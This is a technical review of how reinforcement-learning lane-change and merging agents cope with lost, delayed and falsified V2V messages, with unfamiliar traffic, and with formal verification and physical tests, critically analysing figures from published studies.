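If a car sends a message every $T$ seconds and each one gets lost with probability $p$, the average time between received messages is

$$\frac{T}{1-p}.$$

If a car sends ten messages a second and each is lost independently, the average time between received messages is 0.11 seconds at 10% loss, 0.2 seconds at 50% and one second at 90%. The probability of losing ten messages in a row is about 0.1% at 50% loss and 35% at 90%.

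These figures assume that each message is lost independently of the others. *DCT-MARL* (2025), a study of platoon control, lists fading, obstruction and interference as causes of packet loss. A truck between two cars can block many messages in a row, so a link that loses few messages on average may still have long gaps between messages.

According to *DCT-MARL*, systems usually respond to a lost message by holding the last value, interpolating from earlier data or switching to a fallback mode. These methods can handle mild losses but often fail to guarantee safety when losses are heavy or traffic changes quickly.

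### When a missing car looks like an open road

The network also needs default input values for when the software has no record of a neighbour. Hou and Graf (2021), in *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas*, trained a proximal policy optimization (PPO) agent that observes six neighbours within 200 m. They fill an empty position ahead with a hypothetical car 200 m away travelling at the speed limit, and an empty position behind with a stationary one 200 m away.

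These values are sensible for an empty lane, but dangerous if the lane contains a car whose messages the ego vehicle has not received. A stopped car 40 m ahead would appear to be 200 m away and travelling at 105 km/h. A fast car 20 m behind in the target lane would appear to be parked 200 m back. A TTC check on these inputs would allow the lane change, because neither imaginary car is getting closer.

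This missing-vehicle fault is inferred from the design, not observed in a test. Hou and Graf assumed that all vehicles were automated and connected, and measured traffic flow, speed, stops, fuel use and emissions. They also left SUMO's collision prevention on, which would have hidden most crashes. The DQN of Yin and colleagues has a similar placeholder for an empty road ahead, so the same inference applies.

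Deleting an old record can therefore be worse than keeping it. In the earlier example, a one-second-old record makes the gap appear 10 m too large, while the placeholder makes it appear 180 m too large. If the software deletes a record after three missed messages in a row, and each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost, then any three consecutive messages have a 2.7% chance of all being lost and triggering the fault. A safer design would keep the record, increase its uncertainty with age, and mark the position as unknown once the record is too old to use.

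### Late and lost messages in simulation

Three studies degraded the messages and measured the results. *SIGN-MAPPO* studied an intersection. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and Kherroubi's study examined merging from a ramp.

| Study | Decision | Learning method | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
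| *SIGN-MAPPO* | Stop or go at an intersection | Multi-agent PPO | Delay of 30–180 ms, or 10–50% loss |
| Tabrizian and colleagues | Acceleration and lane change on a ramp | Soft actor-critic | Delay of up to 2 s |
| Kherroubi | Acceleration on a ramp | Actor-critic | Mean delay of 10–90 ms with 10–90% loss |

Actor-critic methods train one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. Soft actor-critic also rewards some randomness in choosing actions.

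#### Crossing an intersection

In *SIGN-MAPPO*, connected cars decided ten times a second whether to stop or go at an intersection without traffic lights. When an update was late or missing, the receiver used the last valid record. The researchers paired each degraded episode with an undisturbed one that had the same traffic.

Bad data mainly made cars wait longer to cross. Crossing times rose by about one to two standard deviations of those in the undisturbed episodes, while collisions and the share of vehicles that got through barely changed. Old records can change the estimated order of arrival and make a car postpone its crossing.

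The effect of packet loss did not rise steadily with the loss rate. The researchers explain that the effect depends on how many messages are lost in a row and how the vehicle moves in the meantime. Losing two messages just as a driver brakes can matter more than losing every second message from a car at constant speed. Testing only at the highest loss rate could therefore miss the worst case.

The collision result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers reported changes in standard deviations. In the main test, 0.10% of vehicles collided, or about four of 4,050. If these were two crashes between two vehicles each, the standard deviation between episodes was about 0.46 percentage points. A rise of half a standard deviation would then look small on the chart but would more than triple the collision rate.

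The cars also made about 40 decisions before the stop line, so a later decision could correct an earlier mistake. An agent that chooses a lane every two seconds, like Fang and colleagues' agent, has far fewer chances to do this, and a car that has already changed lanes cannot undo the other driver's braking.

The researchers separately degraded the messages in which automated cars announced whether they meant to stop or go. This had a smaller effect than degrading the position and speed data, which the policy and its safety check both used at every decision.

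#### Merging with data up to two seconds old

Tabrizian and colleagues tested a car that got all its data on other traffic from a roadside unit. As a stress test, they delayed the messages by a random time between zero and two seconds. In field experiments they cite, such messages normally arrived within about 100 ms.

The full system received the old observation, its age, and the car's own actions since then. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, combined them into an estimate of the present situation. The researchers removed parts of this input and ran 500 merges in dense traffic with each of three random seeds.

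| Information given to the policy | Merged | Collided | Did not merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old observation only | 41.25% | 56.75% | 2.00% |
| Old observation and its age | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Old observation and past actions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Positions corrected at constant speed | 94.94% | 4.79% | 0% |
| Old observation, age and past actions | 99.80% | 0% | 0.20% |

The simple correction for speed removed most of the collisions, as expected from the table of gap errors. The remaining collisions were probably due partly to drivers changing speed during the delay.

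Training failed to converge for the two rows with 100% collisions, so they are not evidence that knowing a message's age is harmful. Another learned method that also used only the latest observation collided in 9.78% of merges in the same traffic, so the 56.75% figure is not a general measure of the harm caused by delay.

Even the full system needed a safety check. Removing it raised the collision rate from zero to 2.40% in dense traffic and from zero to 14.84% in medium traffic. The check compares the current gap with the distance needed to brake, but a car that depends on late roadside data has only an outdated value for that gap. If the simulator supplied the current gap, the check had better information than it would on a road.

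The policy was trained on evenly distributed delays, and it also had no collisions under four other delay patterns, including long bursts of high delay. With no collisions in 1,500 merges per pattern, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate for each pattern is about 0.2%, if the merges were independent. No delay in these patterns exceeded two seconds, and the study did not include packet loss. Surrounding vehicles had top speeds of only 8 to 13 m/s, so the result may not apply to a car approaching at motorway speed.

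#### Merging when most messages get lost

Kherroubi tested 25 combinations of message delay and loss, with 10,000 merges for each. The simulated ramp joined a motorway with traffic at 22 to 34 m/s, and the policy controlled only the car's acceleration.

The new method, called Blind Actor-Critic, changes the learning target to account for irregular messages. If the next message arrives after $n$ time steps instead of one, the target is

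$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k + \gamma^n V(s'),$$

where $\hat r_k$ are estimates of the missing rewards and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state received. The method can estimate these rewards by interpolating between the known ones, so it doesn't need to guess where every car was. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a wait of five steps, the next state counts for 0.90 instead of 0.98. A DQN could use the same target by replacing $V(s')$ with the highest Q-value in $s'$, but Kherroubi did not test this.

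| Method | Collisions | Emergency braking | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on regular data | 15 | 23 | 109 km/h |
| Trained on late and lost data | 7 | 7 | 109 km/h |
| The same, with missing positions estimated | 15 | 27 | 113 km/h |
| Blind Actor-Critic | 0 | 0 | 114 km/h |

Training the ordinary method on faulty data cut its collisions from 15 to 7, although a drop this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The new method's advantage is clearer. If these counts cover all 250,000 merges, the upper bound on its collision rate is about one in 83,000 merges, and even the worst method had only about one collision in 17,000.

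Performance depended more on loss than on delay when at least half the messages were lost. This fits the earlier calculation for a car that sends ten messages a second. A mean delay of 90 ms makes the data about one message interval old, while 90% loss leaves an average of one second between messages.

Kherroubi's result also shows that a car can tolerate bad messages without driving more slowly. But the policy only adjusted the car's speed for a merge the car had to make, so the test cannot show whether a lane-changing agent would reject more gaps.

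### False messages

A false message can be more dangerous than a missing one because it arrives on time and looks normal. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) tested 76 kinds of false message in a simulation with 1,870 vehicles. A fifth of the vehicles were assigned to send false messages, and 150 others followed fixed rules to adjust their speed in response to messages. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning or lane-change decisions.

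| Messages | All collisions | Collisions involving a car that was acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66 | 0 |
| False speed or forward motion | 105 | 17 |
| False position, or a car that disappears | 74 | 1 |
| False direction of travel | 75 | 0 |
| False identities or cars that do not exist | 76 | 7 |
| False acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| All groups combined | 66 | 7 |

Only false speed stands out clearly. Two honest runs with about 66 collisions each would typically differ by about 11 by chance, and each case ran once, with the same random seeds. The last column is more specific, but Gaber and colleagues point out that it shows an association, not proof that the message caused the crash.

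In one recorded case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind sped up in response and hit it at 6.6 m/s. A lane-changing agent could make a similar mistake if a slow car in the target lane reported a high speed.

Danger can also rise without an increase in collisions. With all groups of falsehoods combined, there were as many collisions as with true messages, but encounters with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds rose from 794 to 859.

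Learned policies can be very sensitive to false inputs. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) found in *Less is More* that small, deliberate errors in the observations caused collisions in more than 90% of runs in most cases. The task was a left turn, however, and the errors did not come from V2V messages. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) found in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* that false vehicle reports raised average waits at a PPO-controlled traffic signal from about 5 seconds to between 15 and 17. Neither result shows how often a lane-changing DQN would fail.

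### What the defences can detect

A digital signature lets the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it. This stops outsiders from inventing messages under another car's identity, but an authorised sender can still lie, and Saleh and colleagues note that stolen credentials can make false data look legitimate. A car with a broken position sensor would also send wrong positions with valid signatures.

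Plausibility checks test whether a message is physically possible and consistent with earlier messages. A car that reports 46 m/s should be 46 m further along after one second, so if its reported position has not changed, the receiver can reject the speed. These checks catch contradictions but miss a false path that is physically possible.

The receiver can also compare a message with what its own sensors or other vehicles detect. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that used neighbours' observations to identify a vehicle that did not exist. Rejecting the false vehicle changed the tested car's decision at a T-junction. This shows that the method can work, but one scenario is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Gaber and colleagues did not measure any defence themselves, because they switched message security off and left the detection of false messages to future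 work.

Checking messages against the ego vehicle's own sensors works least well where the messages are most useful. Radar can expose a false message about the car behind if it detects that car, but then the ego vehicle hardly needs the message. When a truck hides the car, the message is valuable but the radar cannot confirm it. Two other vehicles with a clear view could help, but if one vehicle in ten is connected, the chance that at least one of the two can report is only 19%.

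Checking messages for accuracy cannot catch every indirect effect of a false one. In Gaber and colleagues' simulation, one car started moving because of a false message and then accurately reported its own movement. A second car responded to that report by speeding up too.

Other defences change the learned policy. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of 86 studies, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues list methods that detect or clean suspicious inputs, train on falsified ones, or combine several models. They argue that designers should choose a defence for a specific threat. For example, a policy trained to tolerate small errors in speed may not be able to handle reports of a car that does not exist.

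### Whether distrust makes the car too cautious

Ignoring a suspicious message is cautious if the message reports that the target lane is clear, because the ego vehicle then waits. But if the message reports a car in that lane, ignoring it makes a lane change more likely.

Ignoring a true report can also do more harm than believing a false one. Under the platoon-joining reward discussed earlier, the agent should accept a collision risk of at most 0.6% to save five seconds. Suppose a report of a hidden car has a 5% chance of being true, and moving over would cause a crash half the time if the car is there. The risk is then 2.5%, so the agent should still wait. Someone sending false reports could use this caution to keep the car in its lane until it misses its exit.

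One way to limit the danger is to let messages block a lane change but never justify one that the car's own sensors can't support. Then neither a lost message nor a false report of an empty lane could cause a lane change by itself. The drawback is that the car may have to wait when it can't see far behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and assumes that a car doing 35 m/s is just beyond its view. With a clear view of 60 m behind, the TTC is 4 seconds, and a 2.5-second limit allows the lane change. If a truck cuts the view to 15 m, the TTC is 1 second and the car has to wait.

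This rule also loses part of the benefit of V2X, because the ego vehicle can no longer use a message to confirm that a hidden space is empty. The rule does not cover false reports about the vehicle's current lane. A false report of a stopped car could make the ego vehicle brake hard in front of a following car.

Timestamps allow the safety margin to be adjusted to the age of each message. If the receiver corrects for closing speed, it needs only 1 m of extra margin for a one-second-old message when the follower is accelerating at 2 m/s². Without timestamps, a receiver that has to allow for a worst case of two seconds would need an extra 24 m, even when the message is new.

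In the merging tests, Tabrizian and colleagues also tried a version of their system with a simpler network for the past actions, and it overreacted so badly that it learned to stand almost still. In dense traffic its average speed was 0.14, compared with about 29.5 for the best version, and it had no collisions and no successful merges. Another version, which received the same information but lacked the special encoder, overreacted less. According to the results table, it collided in 0.13% of merges and failed to merge in 2.46%, although the text gives the second figure as the collision rate. If the table is right, better processing of old data mainly made this policy less hesitant.

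## Tests in traffic the agent was not trained on

A policy can fail even with perfect data if the traffic differs from the traffic it was trained in. Researchers test for this by changing the simulated drivers after training, replaying recordings of real drivers, or adding a driver trained to provoke crashes. Others analyse the neural network mathematically to find unsafe decisions.

### Why a Q-network can be confidently wrong

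A Q-network assigns a value to every action in every situation, including situations that never occurred in training. The value does not show how much relevant training the network has had. A lane change can receive a value of 3.2 whether the network trained on thousands of similar examples or none.

In unfamiliar traffic, a Q-network's value estimates depend on how it extrapolates from its training data. Many Q-networks are piecewise linear, so far from that data they extrapolate in a straight line, but danger often grows faster. Suppose the follower in the target lane is 60 m back. It must brake at 0.21 m/s² if it is closing at 5 m/s, and at 0.83 m/s² if it is closing at 10 m/s. A straight line through these two points gives 3.3 m/s² at a closing speed of 30 m/s, but the true figure is 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

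Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, deliberately tested an agent in situations outside its training. They trained a double DQN to drive a 16 m truck at up to 25 m/s on a three-lane motorway, among cars with desired speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. In that traffic it had only occasional collisions. They then put a stopped car in its lane, with slow vehicles blocking the next lane, and the truck braked too late. In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while the truck was stuck behind a slow vehicle. The truck changed into that lane, and the car could not brake in time. These are single demonstrations, so they do not give a crash rate.

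### Simulated drivers who always brake

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even from the traffic it trains on. The human drivers in most studies follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or a similar rule that makes them brake for any vehicle ahead. *Deep reinforcement learning-based multi-lane mixed traffic ramp merging strategy* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses IDM drivers who have little freedom to change lanes. Researchers often make the even simpler assumption that the surrounding vehicles stand still or hold a constant speed, according to *Deep reinforcement learning for decision making of autonomous vehicle in non-lane-based traffic* (Fei, Xing and colleagues, 2025).

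Many simulations add random noise to drivers' acceleration or give drivers different desired speeds. This makes traffic less regular, but every driver still notices the ego vehicle and brakes for it.

An agent trained only among attentive drivers can learn that cutting in is harmless. Suppose moving into a tight gap earns 2 points and a collision loses 100. If the driver behind always brakes in time, the lane change is worth 2 points. If one driver in 20 fails to brake, its expected value is $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 100 = -3.1$, but the agent still values it at 2.

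A penalty for disturbing the follower helps by discouraging the agent from choosing tight gaps. Hoel and colleagues deduct 10 points, the same as for a collision, if the truck makes another vehicle brake harder than 4.5 m/s². However, the agent still never encounters a driver who fails to react.

Simulated lane changes can also be unrealistically quick. In SUMO's default setting, a vehicle jumps from one lane to the next in a single time step. Hoel and colleagues set each lane change to take four seconds. If a follower is closing at 10 m/s and does not slow down, the gap shrinks by 40 m in that time. Training with instant lane changes leaves out this shrinking gap and the seconds when the car is partly in both lanes and could be hit by traffic in either.

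### Changing the traffic after training

In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when human drivers gain an option they did not have during training. They simulated a bottleneck modelled on the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then one. The automated cars controlled their speed but not their lane, and learned to hold traffic back before the merge, which kept the merge from jamming. With 3,500 vehicles an hour arriving, the best agents raised the outflow from about 1,550 vehicles an hour to about 1,820 with 5% of vehicles automated and 2,030 with 40%.

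No vehicle could change lanes during training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the human drivers change lanes, without retraining the agents, the outflow fell sharply at low automation rates. Whenever an automated car drove on, human drivers quickly moved into its lane and followed it into the bottleneck. The effect was smaller at high automation rates because another automated car soon reached the front of the queue.

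Instant lane changes could bias this result in either direction. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that their simulated drivers change lanes more aggressively than is physically possible, so the real loss might be smaller. Fei and colleagues argue that treating sideways movement as instantaneous understates its effect on traffic. Both can be true, since simulated drivers may move into too many gaps while each lane change disturbs traffic too little.

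In an experiment that measured traffic flow but not collisions, agents trained at 10% automation did much worse at 40% than agents trained for that rate. An automated car has about nine human-driven cars behind it at 10%, but only one or two at 40%, so the right waiting time differs. Training at random rates between 5% and 40% largely solved this, and agents with the most complete data then achieved an outflow of about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every rate.

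There is less evidence on how lane-changing agents perform at new traffic densities. In the ring-road experiment by Dong and colleagues, the distance-weighted network lost its advantage over LC2013 when traffic was much lighter than in training. This does not prove that the network transferred badly, because good lane choices make less difference on an emptier road. An unweighted sum has a more basic problem, which is that its inputs grow with the number of senders.

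An agent can fail much more often when other drivers brake harder than those in training. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained an agent on a single lane among IDM drivers. Like a Q-network for three actions, its network had one output each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car took the action with the highest output. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the agent crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although it could have avoided the crash from every starting position.

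Prebet and colleagues attribute this largely to the training traffic, in which the car ahead rarely braked hard. But the test also gave the ego vehicle weaker brakes than in training, so the other drivers' new behaviour does not explain the whole result. They trained a second agent among cars that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but in this test the ego vehicle had the same brakes as in training.

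The study also gives indirect evidence of how a policy can fail when it is moved to another simulator. In the simulator's original configuration, "brake" meant lowering the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s after the agent chose "brake". A network trained with one definition of "brake" could behave quite differently under another, even in identical traffic.

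### Replaying recorded traffic

With recordings of real traffic, such as highD from Germany and NGSIM from the United States, researchers don't have to make up how human drivers behave. They typically replace one recorded car with the ego vehicle, and the other cars cannot react to it, as in the experiment by Krasowski and colleagues.

A recorded follower cannot react to the ego vehicle, so it can hit the ego vehicle even when a real driver would have avoided the crash by braking gently. Counting all crashes with recorded followers makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, but excluding them all hides lane changes that would have forced a real driver into an emergency stop.

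The recorded cars may also be reacting to the car that researchers removed. If a driver slowed down to let that car in, the same gap opens for the ego vehicle, even if it never signalled. This makes lane changing look easier than it would be in real traffic. Researchers can switch a recorded car to a driver model once the ego vehicle gets in its way, but the follower's reaction is then once again simulated rather than recorded.

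Recorded traffic is therefore most useful for testing whether an agent can handle realistic speeds and gaps, and much less useful for testing how safely it cuts in.

### Learning from recordings

An agent can also learn offline, from recordings, without driving. Kalweit and colleagues trained a constrained Q-network on highD, which contains 147 hours of traffic. They divided the five seconds before and after each lane change into two-second steps, which gave about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes.

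Such data contain almost no collisions. At the rough human rate estimated earlier, one crash per 1.9 million lane changes, a sample of 5,000 lane changes has about a 1 in 380 chance of including a crash. The collision penalty therefore has almost no effect on training, however large it is.

Offline learning also leaves overestimates uncorrected, much as training behind a safety check does. If no recorded driver moved into an occupied gap, no recorded outcome can lower an inflated estimate for that move. If that estimate is the highest in its state, the learning target uses it and spreads the error to earlier states.

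The restricted learning target of Kalweit and colleagues offers some protection because it excludes actions that break the safety rules, even if the training data contain no crashes. But the target can still include an allowed action whose value the network overestimates.

Another limitation is that every clip contains a completed lane change, so the data include few cases in which a driver waited beside a gap and decided not to take it. An agent needs such cases to learn when to wait.

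### Searching for failures with a difficult driver

Dangerous behaviour is rare in both recorded and simulated traffic, so waiting for it takes a long time. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained another driver to provoke it. The ego vehicle used a double DQN with a safety check on a three-lane motorway. The other driver earned points when the ego vehicle caused a crash, and more if the ego vehicle made no attempt to avoid it. The other driver lost points for causing a crash itself, which discouraged ramming.

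The table gives the number of crashes for which the ego vehicle was mainly responsible, per million episodes.

| Cars in the simulation | Normal traffic | With the difficult driver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 |

With 10 cars, the most common failure accounted for 504 of the 1,172 crashes. The ego vehicle moved into the middle lane from the left while another car moved in from the right, and the ego vehicle did not abandon the lane change. Zhang and colleagues blame the ego vehicle because Chinese law requires the car on the left to give way. Some of these crashes would not count under a different law, but even excluding all 504 would leave 13 times as many crashes as in normal traffic.

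The search also revealed a flaw in the reward. The ego vehicle received the same penalty for hitting another car as for being hit. In one episode, it faced a crash with either the car ahead or the car behind. It abandoned its lane change and hit the car ahead, a crash for which it was at fault.

These figures show that a low crash rate in normal traffic can depend on other drivers never doing certain lawful things. They do not estimate crash rates on real roads, where few drivers try to provoke a collision. A search that found no failures would be weaker evidence, since another driver might still cause some.

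### Using disagreement as a warning

Designers can train an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations instead of trying to anticipate every unusual driver. Hoel and colleagues did this for a truck in 2020, using ten Q-networks, each trained on a different random sample of the truck's experience. If the networks' estimates of an action's value differ widely, the agent treats that value as uncertain.

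Different samples alone may not produce enough disagreement. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that resampling cannot represent uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. If no sample contains a stopped car, all ten networks could give it the same wrong value. Their remedy is to add a fixed random network $p_k$ to each trained network $f_k$:

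$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a).$$

Training adjusts $f_k$ to compensate for the random part only in familiar states, so the ten values tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the random part.

Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the ten values by their mean. If the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the ratio is 0.01, which was typical of familiar traffic. The agent rejected any action with a ratio above 0.02 and chose the best of the rest. If none remained, it stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

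This prevented both of the crashes described earlier. The networks disagreed as soon as the stopped car came within the 200 m sensor range, and the truck braked. At 4 m/s², it needs about 78 m to stop from 25 m/s. When the fast car approached from behind, disagreement about changing lanes exceeded the limit of 0.025, so the truck slowed gently and moved over after the car had passed. A limit of 0.03 might have allowed this second crash.

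*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) later measured how much more cautious agents became at intersections, where the fallback was to stop. One limit applied to disagreement between networks, and another to the spread of outcomes the agent expected even in familiar traffic.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble without limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
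| Ensemble with a limit on spread | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| The same, with a limit on disagreement | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ensemble with only a stricter limit on spread | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Adding the limit on disagreement took only 1.7 seconds longer, while tightening the limit on spread took 24 seconds longer. However, the drop in the collision rate from 0.3% to zero is only about three collisions per 1,000 test episodes. When crossing traffic was faster than in training, a strict limit on disagreement kept collisions low, but the car ran out of time in more episodes.

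Stopping before an intersection is usually a safe fallback, but braking on a motorway is less safe because a false alarm endangers the vehicle behind. If the truck brakes to a stop from 25 m/s at 4 m/s², a follower 10 m behind at the same speed who takes one second to react must brake at about 5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The fallback also helps little halfway through a lane change, because the truck could not abandon the manoeuvre once it had started.

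### What formal verification has proved

Disagreement can signal an unfamiliar situation, but a lack of disagreement does not prove that a decision is safe. Formal verification checks every input in a defined range instead of a sample. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), it can produce a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the system can reach, or a list of unsafe regions. Checking that small input changes leave the output unchanged is not enough, because each action affects the inputs that follow.

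Prebet and colleagues proved that a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead indefinitely if it always keeps enough room to stop. This stopping condition resembles the sudden-braking check of Shi and colleagues, with the ego vehicle as the follower. It assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible, while the ego vehicle's full braking is only as strong as it can count on. Each action must also leave enough room for the ego vehicle to travel until its next decision and then stop.

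A check of the two networks found that neither always chose safe actions. The first had 14,917 regions of unsafe decisions, and the second had 11,059, despite having no crashes in 1,000 test runs. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with an IDM driver ahead and 8,713 with a driver ahead who braked hard. In a few of these, even full braking failed to prevent a crash, but only because the simulator's time steps were too coarse.

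The two region counts show that a network can pass a thousand test runs and still have thousands of unsafe regions, if the runs rarely start in one of them. The counts cannot be used to compare the two networks' safety, because the first check covered two cars and the second covered up to five.

The proof therefore applies to the stopping condition, not to either network on its own. When Prebet and colleagues added a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, the first agent had no crashes in the emergency-braking test and did not become too cautious. Its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

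The guarantee assumes a single straight lane, accurate data, and known limits on speed, acceleration and braking. The ego vehicle must make decisions often enough and start with enough room to stop. When checking the second network with more than two cars, Prebet and colleagues also assumed that each additional car was faster than the one behind it. The proof assumes that no vehicle cuts in, so it does not cover lane changes.

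Large networks are also hard to verify, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Prebet and colleagues reduced their second network to two layers of 16 neurons, and the analysis still took 1.9 hours. The networks in Hoel and colleagues' truck were larger, with two layers of 64 neurons plus two layers that processed data on other vehicles.

Research on multi-lane roads has mostly verified something other than the neural network. For example, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external safety check to keep a distance of 20 m on two- and three-lane motorways. The ego vehicle's speed stays between 20 and 29 m/s, so the guarantee cannot cover a fully blocked road, where the car would have to stop.

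*Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020) addresses a lane change in front of a human driver, but its controller plans with a model of the vehicles' motion rather than a Q-network. The guarantee assumes that the human driver's acceleration stays within a limit learned from road data, so it does not cover a driver who speeds up more than this to close the gap.

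## Physical tests and road data

Simulations and proofs depend on assumptions about brakes, sensors, radios and other drivers. Physical tests replace some of these assumptions with real equipment, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use model cars or short routes. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres, but their crash records reflect all of a vehicle's driving, of which choosing a lane is only one part.

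### Model cars with real radios

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested learned lane changing on one-tenth-scale cars. Each car had lidar, a depth camera and motion sensors, and sent the others data about its own movement and any obstacles it detected. The messages took about 10 to 20 ms over Wi-Fi. Smith and colleagues used the measured delays to train the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, with either a fixed delay or one that varied over time. They then ran the policy on the cars without retraining it.

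The policy used a form of PPO, not a DQN, but it chose from a similar list of actions: keep the lane, change lanes, speed up, brake or make an emergency stop. An extra Q-network estimated how badly an action could turn out if the observations were wrong.

The safety check, which Smith and colleagues call a shield, adjusts a command instead of simply blocking it. It uses a control barrier function $h$, a safety margin that must stay at or above zero. If the policy's command is $u_{\text{ref}}$, the shield looks for the closest command $u$ that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

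$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h.$$

Suppose the margin $h$ is the gap minus the required gap, and $\kappa$ is 0.5 per second. The margin may then shrink at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m, but at only 1 m/s when it is 2 m. The car can therefore approach another vehicle quickly from far away, but has to slow its approach as the margin runs out. Smith and colleagues also enlarged the margin to allow for old messages. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

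The researchers tested three versions on a model three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, with zero, one and two obstacles. The table lists the collisions in that order, followed by the range of completion times.

| Version | Highway collisions | Highway time | Oval collisions | Oval time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and shield | 0, 0, 0 | 34.2–36.1 s | 0, 0, 0 | 47.6–49.7 s |
| Shield only | 0, 1, 1 | 36.7–38.5 s | 0, 1, 1 | 54.8–57.1 s |
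| Messages only | 1, 2, 3 | 31.8–33.0 s | 1, 2, 3 | 41.3–43.1 s |

The shield slowed the cars, as safety checks often do in simulation. With messages available, the cars took 8% to 9% longer on the highway with the shield than without it, and 15% longer on the oval. With the shield on, cars that received messages finished sooner than those that did not, and had no collisions.

Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs produced these counts, so readers cannot calculate collision rates. If every version drove equally often, the evidence for the shield is strong, because two equally safe versions would split 12 collisions this way only once in 4,096 times. The evidence for messages is weaker, because all four collisions would fall on the version without messages about 6% of the time by chance.

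The shield also uses the messages to locate other cars, so switching off the radio takes data away from both the policy and the shield. The test therefore cannot show whether the messages led to better lane choices or just gave the shield better data on where other cars were. The test without the shield may also have exaggerated the shield's value. If Smith and colleagues removed it only after training, some of the 12 collisions may have happened because the policy had learned to rely on it, as Krasowski and colleagues found with a similar check.

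In 50 simulated episodes, the full system had no collisions, while the version without the shield had 42. Another version with the shield had 28. The notes to the results say this version had no communication delay, but the discussion says it had no communication. Its 28 collisions are evidence of a safety benefit from communication only if the discussion is correct.

The measured delays were also short. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a 20 ms delay causes an error of only 0.2 m in the gap. These tests show that the system works with a good radio link, but they don't show whether it can cope with a bad one.

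### More crashes outside the simulator

In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy's performance drops outside the simulator it was trained in. They trained a multi-agent PPO policy at a simulated intersection, then tested it on a larger map that also had a motorway loop and ramps. Three cars drove this map in the training simulator, in a "digital twin" that imitated the real cars' sensors and motors, and on a physical track at 1:18 scale. The team did 27 runs of 18 seconds in each environment.

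| Environment | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical track | 4.49 | 0.73 m/s |

The physical cars collided about 12 times as often as those in the training simulator. That difference is more than three times its standard error, while the difference in collision rate between the digital twin and the physical track is less than twice its standard error. These comparisons somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 27 runs came from only three trained policies and three sets of starting positions.

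The policy controlled the cars poorly even before the transfer, so real sensors and motors are not the only explanation. In the training simulator, where the policy's commands moved the cars directly, the cars drove outside their lanes for 46 m per 100 m. In the other two environments, a separate controller turned the commands into a path and followed it, which reduced this distance to 39 m per 100 m in the digital twin.

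Beerwerth and colleagues limited their physical experiment to three cars because, in earlier tests with five, collisions were so frequent that people had to keep stepping in. The published rate therefore leaves out the denser traffic in which the policy did worst. An overhead camera also tracked every car's position, an advantage that road vehicles lack.

In the 2025 study *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, a small car with a reinforcement learning policy moved right to overtake a slow vehicle, with the help of a motion-capture system that measured positions 200 times a second. The test showed that the car could perform the manoeuvre, but not that it could detect a fast car behind a truck.

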